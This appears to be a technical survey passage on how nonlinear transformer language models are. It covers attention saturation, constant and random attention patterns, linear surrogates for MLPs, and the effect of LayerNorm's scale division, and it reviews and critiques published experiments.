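Lowering the gap by 8 lowers the weight by 0.88, about 45 times what the gradient predicts. Raising it by 8 barely changes the weight, by less than the gradient predicts. So a saturated head barely responds to small changes but is strongly nonlinear for large ones. A small change to a vector keeps the head in its flat region, but swapping a word replaces a whole key and may move the head across the steep part of the softmax curve. For this reason, attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate what activation patching would measure, can miss saturated heads. A variant called AtP* corrects for this by recomputing the softmax.

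The softmax needs a larger score gap to saturate in a longer text. If 999 other positions all score 6 below the top one, their small weights add up, and the top position gets a weight of only 0.29. It would need a lead of about 12.9 to reach 0.9975 again.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 makes a head more selective and concentrates its nonlinearity near ties. With two positions, the slope of one position's attention weight against the difference in scores is 0.25 at a tie. Multiplying the scores by four raises that slope to 1 but makes the curve flatter almost everywhere else. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) describes the same trade-off in terms of the softmax temperature $T$, which divides the scores. Where the two largest scores swap order, the gradient grows as $1/T$, so a very selective head shifts its attention abruptly there.

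### Replacing the patterns with constants

We can test how much a language model relies on this nonlinearity by giving a head the same attention pattern for every text. Unlike a frozen pattern, this constant pattern contains no information about the particular text, so the head is linear on all inputs.

The best-known early test used models that fill in hidden words rather than generate text. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each attention head's pattern in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa with its average over many texts. They left the models' other weights unchanged and trained a small classifier on top for each of six tasks. Scores fell by 8% on average when every pattern was constant, but there was little or no loss in almost all cases when only half were. Models that scored higher with their original attention patterns lost more when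 those patterns were replaced.

The 8% is hard to interpret without knowing how well the models would do with no attention at all. Hassid and colleagues also tested that, and their results for the smaller RoBERTa model show how much the answer depends on the task:

| Task | Original | Constant average patterns | Attention set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Tagging parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
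| Movie-review sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Judging grammaticality | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Constant attention patterns kept about nine tenths of what attention contributed to tagging names. They kept only a quarter of what it contributed to judging whether one sentence implies another, although the drop from 0.78 to 0.69 looks modest by itself.

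The damage was also larger on the task the models had been trained for, filling in hidden words, where their log perplexity rose from about 2 to 3 or more. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to specialization during training and not to a greater need for attention, because the log perplexity of ELECTRA, which was trained with a different objective, rose by only 0.44. But the comparison is weak evidence, because ELECTRA started at 3.51, much worse than the other models, and so had less room to deteriorate.

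Later experiments trained next-token predictors with constant attention patterns from the start, so the rest of the model could adapt to them. In one variant by Xue and colleagues, the queries and keys always came from the same stored passage, and only the values came from the input. The patterns could therefore change during training but never depended on the input. This model's perplexity on WikiText was 79.1, compared with 38.1 for ordinary attention and 993.5 for a model that could not move information between positions. Measured in log perplexity, constant patterns gave about three quarters of the improvement that ordinary attention gave over that last model.

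The missing quarter was concentrated in particular abilities. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its wider context, fell from 22.9% to 1.4%. Average accuracy on seven standard question sets fell only from 51.9% to 50.0%, so those tests are poor at detecting the loss. When every other layer had ordinary attention, perplexity recovered to 38.5 and LAMBADA accuracy to 20.3%.

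Another variant computed queries and keys from the bare token embeddings, so its attention patterns changed with the text but could not use anything computed by earlier layers. Its perplexity was 79.9, no better than with constant patterns, and its LAMBADA accuracy was 3.3%. This suggests that the patterns need to depend on the output of earlier layers. It also fits the previous section's account of induction heads, which need keys that a bare embedding cannot supply.

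### Random patterns, and random queries and keys

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, went further with a model called MixiT, in which the attention weights are random numbers, drawn once and never trained. The value matrices, MLPs and embeddings train as usual. They compared it with an ordinary transformer and with a second variant, Frozen-QK, where only the query and key *matrices* keep their random starting values. Despite its name, Frozen-QK still has patterns that depend on the input, because the vectors that those matrices multiply change with the text. (The perplexities below are converted from log perplexity.)

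| Test | Ordinary | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking balanced brackets | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Looking up a value among up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Repeated induction steps | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Perplexity on WikiText-103 | 16.1 | 21.5 | 41.7 |
| Perplexity on FineWeb-Edu | 21.1 | 23.6 | 59.1 |

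MixiT matched the ordinary transformer on tasks where the MLPs can work from a fixed mixture of the tokens, such as addition, where the digits to be combined are always in the same places. It failed where the model has to find something whose position varies from text to text. In language modelling, MixiT's perplexity is more than two and a half times the ordinary transformer's. Dong and colleagues call the two surprisingly close, but they look close because of the logarithmic scale.

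Frozen-QK recovered most of the difference, and a model that had solved the lookup task contained an induction head. A plausible explanation is that training shaped the embeddings, values and MLPs to write information where the random matrices would match it. So lookup requires attention patterns that respond to the input, but not trained query and key matrices. Training those matrices still helps. Frozen-QK's lookup accuracy fell sooner than the ordinary model's as the number of pairs grew, and its perplexity was 34% higher on WikiText-103.

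Dong and colleagues also prove that a single layer with random query and key matrices, given enough heads, can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, provided each position's output depends only on that position and earlier ones. They argue that MixiT cannot, because its mixing of tokens is linear in the input. But this argument covers only the mixing step, and MixiT's MLPs are nonlinear and can work on the mixtures. Giving MixiT more heads, and therefore more mixtures, improved its addition and bracket matching. Its failures at lookup are better evidence of its limits than this argument.

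### Which heads can do without input-dependent patterns

If a model works nearly as well with ordinary attention in only half of its layers, many heads may not need patterns that respond to the text. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) looked for such heads in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* Halfway through training a model with 124 million parameters, they measured how much each head's pattern varied between texts and replaced the least variable patterns with their averages. By the end of training, perplexity was 0.77% higher with a quarter of the patterns replaced and 2.49% higher with half replaced. In a model with a billion parameters, the increases were 0.51% and 2.03%.

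The replaced heads were mostly in early layers and spread their attention widely. Their average patterns were simple enough that the researchers could reduce each one to a preference for certain absolute positions plus a preference for certain distances, with almost no further effect on perplexity.

These effects are small only when the rest of the model has time to adapt. Replacing a quarter of the heads after training raised perplexity by 8.2%. The effects are also small partly because the heads were dispensable. In a comparison at the 50% rate, using constant patterns raised perplexity by 2.5%, while deleting the same heads raised it by 3.0%. When the heads were chosen at random, constant patterns raised it by 3.6%.

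There is less evidence about the effect of constant attention patterns on current models that aren't retrained. When 10% of the heads in Qwen3-4B were given constant patterns, average accuracy on five tasks fell by 0.37 percentage points, and it fell further when more heads were changed. Accuracy on standard tasks may understate the damage, as it did in the experiments by Xue and colleagues.

Li and colleagues therefore also tested lookup directly. They trained their small models briefly on texts with eight key–value pairs, then tested them on texts of the same length with 64. The model with a quarter of its heads replaced answered 54% correctly, compared with 26% for the ordinary model. This advantage did not carry over to longer texts, and it appeared inconsistently when they replaced heads in a model that had already learned the task. Still, the model could do lookup without input-dependent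 patterns in a quarter of its heads, whereas MixiT, which had no such patterns in any head, could hardly do it at all.

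## What the MLP's activation function contributes

The MLP's activation function is the second source of nonlinearity in a block. Without it, an ungated MLP reduces to one affine map. For example, a toy MLP with one input and two hidden neurons can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and add them to get $|x|$, which no affine map can produce. Without the ReLUs, the output is $x + (-x) = 0$ for every input.

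### Switches, curves and products

If we collect the on/off switches of all the hidden neurons in a ReLU MLP in a diagonal matrix $D(x)$, the MLP becomes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{proj}}\,D(x)\,(W_{\text{fc}}x + b_{\text{fc}}) + b_{\text{proj}}$$

As long as no switch flips, $D(x)$ is constant and the MLP is affine. A ReLU MLP is therefore a large collection of affine maps, and the input determines which one applies. The toy MLP has two, $x$ for positive inputs and $-x$ for negative ones.

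GELU and Swish both make the switch gradual. Swish has a more general form, $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x)$, in which $\beta$ controls how sharply the curve bends. At $\beta = 0$ the function is the straight line $x/2$, at $\beta = 1$ it is the usual Swish (also called SiLU), at $\beta = 1.7$ it is close to GELU, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches ReLU.

The choice among these three curves seems to matter little. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared models with 223 million parameters and found a final loss of 1.865 with ReLU, 1.863 with GELU and 1.865 with Swish. Two less common curves, ELU and SELU, did worse (1.942 and 1.967). Gated MLPs did better, with losses as low as 1.807.

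A gated MLP computes $P\big((Wx) \odot \sigma(Vx)\big)$, where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\sigma$ is the activation function. With Swish as $\sigma$, this is SwiGLU, which comes from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). If we remove $\sigma$, each hidden neuron computes

$$(w \cdot x)(v \cdot x) = x^\top (w v^\top)\, x$$

This is quadratic, so doubling $x$ quadruples the result. Such an MLP is called bilinear because it is linear in each of the two factors.

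Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used this form to read computations directly from the weights. For any direction in the output, they combine the matrices $wv^\top$ into one symmetric matrix with eigenvectors $e_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The output along that direction is then exactly $\sum_i \lambda_i (e_i^\top x)^2$, and a few terms often approximate it well. In a small model trained on children's stories, they found a feature that needs both a negation such as "not" and a feature that makes negative words more likely. Neither input activates it much alone, but together they do, which makes positive words more likely. An affine map can't do this, because it adds the effects of its inputs separately.

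Bilinear MLPs perform almost as well as SwiGLU MLPs. When Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models on the same amount of data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear MLPs and 1.321 with SwiGLU. With equal training time, the difference almost vanished. The researchers also removed the curve from the activation function of TinyLlama-1.1B, a trained model with SwiGLU, by lowering $\beta$ to zero over 120 million tokens and then training on another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a control that kept the curve, which means its perplexity was roughly 5% higher.

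A gated MLP can mostly do without its activation function, but this does not make it nearly linear, because products of linear functions can be very far from linear. For example, if $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, the best affine fit to $x^2$ is the constant 1, with an $R^2$ of zero. Balogh cites bilinear MLPs to help explain why linear surrogates work well, but that argument fails for the same reason.

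### How linear a bent neuron can look

Conversely, a sharply bent function can look fairly linear. When a function's input is normally distributed with variance 1, the slope of its best-fit line equals its average derivative. This is Stein's lemma, which *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* uses to calculate its approximations. For a single ReLU neuron, the derivative is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so the slope is the share of inputs that turn the neuron on.

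| Mean of the input | Share of inputs that turn the neuron on (= slope) | $R^2$ of the best line |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.09 |
| −1 | 16% | 0.37 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.99 |

When the input has a mean of zero, the line has a slope of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The neuron's output has a variance of $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2\pi} \approx 0.341$, so the line explains 73% of it. The remaining 27% comes from the second term in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}|x|$, whose variance the line can't explain because $|x|$ is uncorrelated with $x$.

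The activation function is the same in every row of the table. If the mean is −2, the neuron is off for 98% of inputs. The best-fitting line is then almost flat, so it misses most of what happens when the neuron turns on and explains only 9% of the variance.

The scores of individual neurons also don't determine the score of the whole MLP. Each neuron in the toy MLP has an $R^2$ of 0.73, but their sum, $|x|$, has an $R^2$ of zero because the linear parts cancel. If the second matrix subtracts them instead, the output is $x$ and the $R^2$ is 1. We therefore can't tell how linear a trained MLP is from its activation function alone.

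*Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network* (2025) introduces TARDIS, a method for speeding up language models. TARDIS replaces GELU with a straight line over the near-linear range where most of a neuron's inputs fall, so it can merge the MLP's two matrices in advance. At run time, a predictor looks for neurons whose inputs are outside that range, and TARDIS recomputes those with the real GELU.

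### Replacing one trained MLP at a time

Balogh tested how much trained models depend on this nonlinearity. He replaced one MLP at a time with the linear surrogate described earlier, a ridge regression fitted to 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. He left the rest of the model unchanged and measured the increase in perplexity.

| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
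| GPT-2 Medium (345M) | 23 of 24 | 9th, +1.6% | 24th, +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | all 36 | 6th, +0.38% | 32nd, +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 6th, +8.6% | 3rd, +118% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 13th, +3.1% | 7th, +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 7th, +7.4% | 3rd, +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | all 32 | 11th, +1.9% | 1st, +513% |

The GPT-2 results are striking, but the table doesn't support some of Balogh's generalizations. He writes that every model has middle layers that can be replaced with under 4% degradation, which isn't true of the layers he tested in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B. He also writes that replacing the first layer is catastrophic across model sizes. However, the first layer is the only one he didn't test in GPT-2 Medium, and replacing it in GPT-2 Large caused only 1.77% degradation. Replacing it caused between 9.5% and 27.1% degradation in the three smaller Pythia models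 and destroyed only Pythia-2.8B.

Balogh suspects that Pythia's MLPs are less linear because they run in parallel with attention and so have to do more of the computation themselves. This is possible, but the two model families also differ in other ways, including how they represent position, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The sample of 10,000 tokens is small. *ReplaceMe* (2025), which replaces pruned blocks of Llama 3 8B with linear maps, recommends about $d^2$ tokens for a map between vectors with $d$ entries, or about a million for GPT-2 Medium and 6.5 million for Pythia-2.8B. This rule is probably stricter than necessary, since each output entry requires only $d + 1$ coefficients. For well-behaved data, standard regression theory implies that fitting on 10,000 tokens increases the squared error on new text by about 11% in GPT-2 Medium and 34% in Pythia-2.8B. A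 small sample makes a surrogate worse, so it can't explain why the drops in performance are small, but it may exaggerate the drops in wider models.

If replacing the MLP with the linear surrogate barely worsens the model's performance, the MLP may be nearly linear, or it may just not affect the predictions much. Comparing this result with the effect of deleting the MLP would help tell these apart.

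### Which tokens need the nonlinearity?

Balogh then trained a gate that routes each position to either the MLP or its surrogate. The simplest version is a logistic regression on the MLP's input. In GPT-2 Medium, the gates sent an average of 40% of positions to the surrogate. Perplexity rose by less than 1%, and at 4 of the 23 layers it fell by up to 0.10%.

The gates were poor at identifying the positions that needed the MLP. Their AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy where guessing scores 0.5, was between 0.54 and 0.61. They still worked because a few positions account for most of the increase in loss from using the surrogate. At the 13th layer, the surrogate raised the loss by 0.003 at the median position and by 0.45 at the 95th percentile.

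Choosing positions at random would achieve some of this success. In GPT-2 Large, replacing the whole first MLP degraded performance by 1.77%, so using the surrogate at a random 53.5% of positions would degrade it by roughly 0.95%. The trained gate used the surrogate equally often and degraded performance by 0.43%. This is better than chance, but the gate's advantage is smaller than a comparison with 1.77% suggests. The gate helped more in the first layer of Pythia-1B, where it sent 8.2% of positions to the surrogate and degraded performance by 0.13%, compared with about 2% for a random choice.

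Further tests did not support Balogh's initial view that the gates had learned to separate function words, such as "the", from content words. Thirteen properties of each token, including its frequency and part of speech, explained at most 1.3% of the variance in how much worse the surrogate did than the MLP. Balogh also identified 221 tokens on which the surrogate did clearly worse on average. Of these, 149 appeared often enough in other Wikipedia articles to check. The surrogate still did clearly worse on only 47 of them, and it did better than the MLP on 40. Across tokens, the gap between the surrogate and the MLP had a correlation of 0.04 between the two sets of articles and −0.06 between Wikipedia and fiction.

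These results are good evidence against deciding in advance which tokens can skip the MLP, but weaker evidence that token identity has no effect. A token could make the list with an average penalty of 0.05 over ten occurrences, and a single occurrence with a penalty of 0.45 adds 0.045 to that average. Many tokens may therefore have been on the list by luck.

Balogh's stronger conclusion, that the need for nonlinearity is "fully contextual", is also overstated. At the last layer, a gate given only the token's embedding had an AUC of 0.567, compared with 0.605 for one given the rest of the input vector. At the other two layers he tested, the difference was at most 0.007. Subtracting the embedding also doesn't remove all information about the token, because earlier layers can add it back to the residual stream. None of these gates predicted the need for nonlinearity well.

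The MLP's own neurons may be more informative. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) found seven neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that are usually on, and an eighth that rarely fires with them. Deleting that layer's MLP raised perplexity by 10.1% where the seven agreed and by 43.3% where their agreement broke down. This shows where the model needs that MLP but not whether it needs the nonlinearity, because deletion also removes the linear part.

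### Replacing several MLPs and fine-tuning

The perplexity increases in the table are for replacing one layer at a time, and they grow quickly when several layers are replaced together. Balogh reports an increase of 1.6–2.5% for each of the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium. If these increases compounded independently, replacing four layers would raise perplexity by at most 10% and replacing twelve by at most 35%. The measured increases were 17.9% and 246%. A likely reason is that each surrogate changes the inputs of the later ones, which then receive vectors unlike those they were fitted to.

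Fine-tuning the rest of the model can repair much of this damage. Balogh replaced middle layers with frozen linear ones, one at a time, and trained the rest of the model for 50 steps after each replacement. Perplexity was lower than before with fewer than five linear layers and the same with five. With twelve, it was 72% higher, even after additional training.

The improvement with few layers does not show that the model was better off without its nonlinear MLPs, because fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also improves an unmodified model on Wikipedia text. Balogh ran this control in a larger experiment with four layers:

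| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Four frozen linear layers, 2,000 training steps | −10.2% |
| The same model after further training | −13.5% |
| Original MLPs, plain fine-tuning | −14.8% |
| Learned mixture of MLP and surrogate in the four layers | −17.3% |

Plain fine-tuning beat both versions with frozen linear layers, so those results don't support Balogh's claim that the four MLPs were "actively harmful". Only the last row might support it. In that version, he started from the model with linear layers, brought back the original MLPs and trained only the gates that mixed the two. The gates gave the MLPs an average weight of 0.36. Since the improvement in this phase came from letting the MLPs contribute again, "harmful" seems like the wrong word. The result suggests that mixing an MLP with its linear surrogate can work better than using the MLP alone, though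 some of the gain may come from the gates' additional parameters.

Whipp independently ran a similar control, fine-tuning only the replaced layer for 200 steps. In the second block of GPT-2 Small, perplexity fell by 6.9 points with a linear layer and by 20.7 with the original MLP. The original MLP also did better in the other two blocks where he compared them.

### Independent measurements

Whipp's fits also show that $R^2$ varies between models as well as between the blocks of GPT-2 Small, so a single number can't describe how linear an MLP is. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function as GPT-2 Small, but its $R^2$ profile is very different. In the second block, $R^2$ is 0.95 in GPT-2 and 0.45 in Pythia, and replacing the MLP with the surrogate raises perplexity by about 1 point in GPT-2 and by 63 in Pythia. The profiles barely changed when Whipp replaced the Wikipedia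 text with *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles, so they seem to reflect what each model learned rather than the test data.

A high $R^2$ does not guarantee that perplexity will rise only slightly when the surrogate replaces the MLP. In the first block of llama-160m, a small model with SwiGLU, the surrogate had an $R^2$ of 0.96 but raised perplexity from 41 to about 117. In two blocks of TinyLlama-1.1B, $R^2$ was 0.04 to 0.07, yet replacing the MLP raised perplexity by only 2.9 to 5.1 points from a base of 19.8. One reason for this mismatch is that $R^2$ gives the most weight to the directions in which the output varies most, and these need not be the ones that matter for prediction. GPT-2 Small's highest score, 0.996 in the third block, comes almost entirely from one such direction. For the median entry of that MLP's output, $R^2$ is 0.16.

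This may also explain why the two researchers' results seem to conflict. Whipp found the lowest $R^2$ in the middle of GPT-2 Small, while Balogh found that replacing an MLP did the least harm in the middle of GPT-2 Medium. Both can be right if the middle MLPs are quite nonlinear but no single one has much influence on the predictions. The models also differ, so this explanation is tentative.

Balogh suggests that future models should put their MLP capacity in the first and last layers and use smaller or linear MLPs in the middle. Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained models of 285 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found nearly the opposite. Models with all their MLPs in the middle 70% of layers did better on several tasks than standard models with the same total number of parameters.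 A layer whose MLP can be made linear in a finished model with little loss in performance isn't necessarily a bad place for an MLP during training.

An MLP that isn't linear might still be close to quadratic. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* found quadratic approximations that explain over 95% of the variance in the outputs. Language models seem different, because when Whipp added a quadratic term to each linear surrogate, the median gain in $R^2$ across 36 blocks was below 0.01. But he restricted this term to 16 products, so a quadratic with more products might do better.

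None of these MLP surveys includes a model with more than 2.8 billion parameters. The evidence on SwiGLU, which many current models use, comes from one small model and two blocks of TinyLlama.

### Changing one feature at a time

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured local linearity instead of fitting surrogates, and tested how far it extends. They trained one sparse autoencoder on an MLP's inputs and another on its outputs, representing each vector as 32 active features from a large dictionary. During training, they penalized large entries in the Jacobian of the output features with respect to the input features, so that each output feature would depend on few input features.

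They then reduced one input feature's activation by 1, a large step given that the median activation was 2.5. In Pythia-410m, the Jacobian predicted the size of the resulting change in an output feature almost exactly for 97.7% of input-output feature pairs. Most of the functions from a single input feature to a single output feature were close to straight lines. Many of the others were flat up to a threshold and linear beyond it.

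This is weaker evidence for linearity than it may seem, because the training pushed most Jacobian entries towards zero, and a pair with almost no connection easily passes the test. Farnik and colleagues also found more linear functions with this training than with ordinary sparse autoencoders, so the method makes the MLP look more linear.

The test also varies one feature at a time, so it misses interactions between features. The function $f(a, b) = ab$ is linear in each input when the other is fixed, but doubling both inputs quadruples the output. The negation feature in the bilinear model depends on this kind of product. An MLP could therefore pass the test for nearly every pair of features and still be far from linear when several features change together.

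### Training without activation functions

Measuring how well a model can do without the MLP's nonlinearity requires training it that way from the start, rather than replacing an MLP in a finished model. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs*, trained models without activation functions in their MLPs because nonlinear operations are slow on encrypted data. They used the GPT-2 Small architecture and 2.1 billion tokens of Python code. Perplexity was 2.69 with GELU, 2.76 with ReLU and 3.38 with no activation function, an increase of about 26% over GELU. The model without activation functions still had attention and LayerNorm, so it was not linear as a whole.

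Removing LayerNorm as well made training fail. Adding learned scaling factors around the MLPs made it stable again and gave a perplexity of 3.48. Penalizing heads that spread their attention too widely, along with learning the softmax temperature, lowered this to 3.21, better than the model that kept LayerNorm. Some of the performance lost by removing activation functions may therefore come from poorly trained attention heads, and not only from what linear MLPs can't compute.

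The results on books were similar. After 1.2 billion training tokens, the best model with neither activation functions nor LayerNorm had 23% higher perplexity than the standard model. After 4.8 billion tokens, the difference was 25%, so more data did not close the gap.

The choice of activation function also matters more without LayerNorm. On the code data, models without LayerNorm had a perplexity of 2.94 with ReLU and 3.20 with GELU. *NerVE* (2026) reports that in GELU models without normalization, the activation functions in early layers hardly spread information beyond a narrow subspace.

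The 26% increase comes from losing capacity as well as nonlinearity. Without an activation function, the 4.7 million parameters in each of GPT-2 Small's MLPs can do no more than a single matrix with 0.6 million. Whipp also fitted a narrow nonlinear MLP, with a quarter of the original's parameters, to the eleventh block of GPT-2 Small. Its $R^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.74 for the linear surrogate. In the second block of llama-160m, the figures were 0.48 and 0.40. The narrow MLPs recovered only a small part of what the linear surrogates had missed, which suggests that much of the activation function's value lies in making a wide hidden layer useful.

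## Why layer normalization usually bends the computation only slightly

The last of the three sources of nonlinearity is LayerNorm's division of each token's vector by the standard deviation of its entries. This division makes every entry of the output depend on every entry of the input. But when the vector has many entries, most changes to it barely affect the standard deviation, so the division is almost the same as multiplying by a constant.

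### Folding in everything except the division

Let $x$ be a token's vector with $d$ entries, and let $P = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/d$ be the centring matrix, which subtracts the mean from each entry. LayerNorm then has three steps:

1. Centre the vector to get $Px$.
2. Divide by the normalization scale $\sigma = \lVert Px \rVert / \sqrt{d}$ to get $y = Px/\sigma$.
3. Multiply each entry by a learned gain and add a learned shift, which gives $g \odot y + b$.

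(As before, the formulas ignore the tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) Only the second step is nonlinear. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, note that the others can be folded into the neighbouring weights. If the next operation multiplies by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $a$, the result is

$$W(g \odot y + b) + a = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,P\big)\,x + (Wb + a)$$

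The product in the large brackets is one fixed matrix, and $Wb + a$ is one fixed bias. The only part of LayerNorm that remains is the factor $1/\sigma$, which differs from token to token. RMSNorm leaves out the centring and, in its usual form, the shift, so there is even less to fold. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2025) lists Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek among the model families that use RMSNorm.

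### What freezing the scale leaves out

Suppose we add a small vector $v$ to $x$. The centred vector changes by $Pv$. Since $\sigma^2 = \lVert Px \rVert^2/d$, the scale changes by $y^\top v / d$ to first order. The quotient rule then gives the change in $y$ as

$$\frac{Pv}{\sigma} - \frac{Px}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{y^\top v}{d} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(P - \frac{y y^\top}{d}\Big)v$$

so the Jacobian of the division, including the centring, is $\frac{1}{\sigma}(P - yy^\top/d)$. Stollenwerk (2025), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, proves the version for RMSNorm, which has the identity matrix in place of $P$, and credits earlier derivations, including one by Xiong and colleagues.

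The squared length of $y$ is $d$, so multiplying $v$ by $yy^\top/d$ gives the part of $v$ that lies along $y$. The Jacobian removes that part, since lengthening a vector doesn't change its normalized version.

Freezing $\sigma$ leaves the matrix $P/\sigma$, which keeps the part of a change along $y$. In a model of width 768, centring leaves 767 directions. The frozen map and the true derivative are the same in 766 of them and differ only along $y$.

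Larger changes are also easy to describe. If $\sigma'$ is the scale after adding $v$, the true output is $P(x+v)/\sigma'$ and the frozen one is $P(x+v)/\sigma$. Both point in the same direction, and the frozen output is too long or too short by the factor $\sigma'/\sigma$. So the entire error depends on how much the scale changes. If the added vector is $t$ times as long as the original and the cosine of the angle between them is $\rho$ (both after centring), then

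$$\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma} = \sqrt{1 + 2\rho t + t^2}$$

Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{768} = 0.036$, positive or negative. The table shows how much the scale grows.

| Length of added vector, relative to the original | Perpendicular | Cosine 0.036 | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 0.04% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 11.8% | 13.4% | 50% |
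| 1 | 41.4% | 44.0% | 100% |

With a cosine of −0.036, a vector a tenth as long as the original increases the scale by only 0.14%.

An error of 0.9% is small compared with the whole output. But the added vector moves the output by only about a tenth of its length, so the error is nearly 9% of that movement. For a parallel vector, the error is 100% of the predicted movement, because the true output doesn't move at all. Freezing the scale therefore approximates the whole output better than it approximates the effect of one small component.

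The same formula describes what happens to a single large entry. Ignoring centring, let $x_i$ be one entry and $R$ the length of the vector formed by all the others. The two are perpendicular, and the normalized entry is

$$y_i = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{R^2 + x_i^2}}$$

For constant $R$, this is an S-shaped curve that is almost straight while $x_i$ is much smaller than $R$ and levels off at $\sqrt{d}$, which is 27.7 for a width of 768. Stollenwerk identifies this curve as the exact entry-by-entry counterpart of RMSNorm.

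### How large real updates are, and at what angle

Training could align the sublayers' outputs with the residual stream or against it, so the random angle is only an assumption. The appendix to *Deja Vu* (2023) roughly supports this assumption for the OPT family of language models. The residual stream was much longer than the sublayer outputs, and the cosine between them was close to zero. In the first layer, however, the output was longer than the stream it was added to.

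*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* measured the cosine between each update and the stream in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. The average cosine was near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive for a while, and largely negative in the rest of the first half. It turned positive again around the middle of the model. An update with a negative cosine partly cancels the stream and can shrink its scale. The positive cosines in the later layers have a limited effect because most of those layers make relatively small updates.

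Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the norm of the residual stream in GPT-2 XL grows by about 4.5% per block between layers 5 and 41. So even the combined update from a block's attention layer and MLP typically changes the stream's length by only a few percent. An update perpendicular to the stream would have to be 30% as long as the stream to produce this growth, while a parallel update would need to be only 4.5% as long. They found that the actual updates are too short to explain the growth without some alignment with the stream, so assuming random angles underestimates how much these updates change the scale.

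Growth of 4.5% per block compounds to almost a factor of five over those 36 blocks. Each normalization could divide by its own constant, so the growth isn't in itself a source of nonlinearity. The variation in scale between tokens at the *same* normalization is what matters for a linear surrogate.

*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) measures how much vector lengths vary in a small pre-norm transformer trained to do addition. The measurement weights each vector by the attention it received and excludes the token that begins every sequence. With this weighting, 90% of the vectors had lengths within 20% of the median. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, its standard deviation is about 12%, and replacing each token's scale with a suitable constant would produce a squared error of about 1.5% of the output's squared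 length. The lengths may vary more in a language model.

Zhu and colleagues plotted LayerNorm's input entries against its output entries for a vision model, a speech model and an image generator. Each token's entries necessarily formed a straight line, which was steeper for tokens with a smaller scale. In early layers, all the points together looked close to a straight line. In many deeper layers they formed an S-shape, because the most extreme inputs belonged to tokens with large scales. About 99% of the points were in the nearly straight middle part of the S.

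This 99% makes normalization look more linear than it is. Lines with different slopes all cross near zero, so small entries lie close together in the plot even if their tokens have quite different scales. The percentage also weights all entries equally, while Zhu and colleagues suspect that the rare extreme entries are why normalization matters. They trained models that replace each normalization with an S-shaped function (tanh) of a learned multiple of $x$, and these performed about as well as ordinary models. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the training loss was 1.60 with the replacement and 1.59 with normalization. So a transformer doesn't need to compute each token's scale, but the experiment doesn't show whether it needs the S-shape, because the replacement has one too.

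### When the effect is not small

The approximation gets worse when a component makes up much of the stream. Early layers, such as the first layer of OPT, are the main example. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the rest of the stream increases the scale by 41%, as the table shows, and removing it reduces the scale by 29%.

An average scale taken from other tokens doesn't work for tokens with unusually long vectors. Baroni and colleagues report that in GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector is nearly ten times as long as those of other tokens. Adding a vector of ordinary size hardly changes such a token's scale, so treating its own scale as constant works well. But dividing by the average scale of other tokens would make its normalized vector nearly ten times too long.

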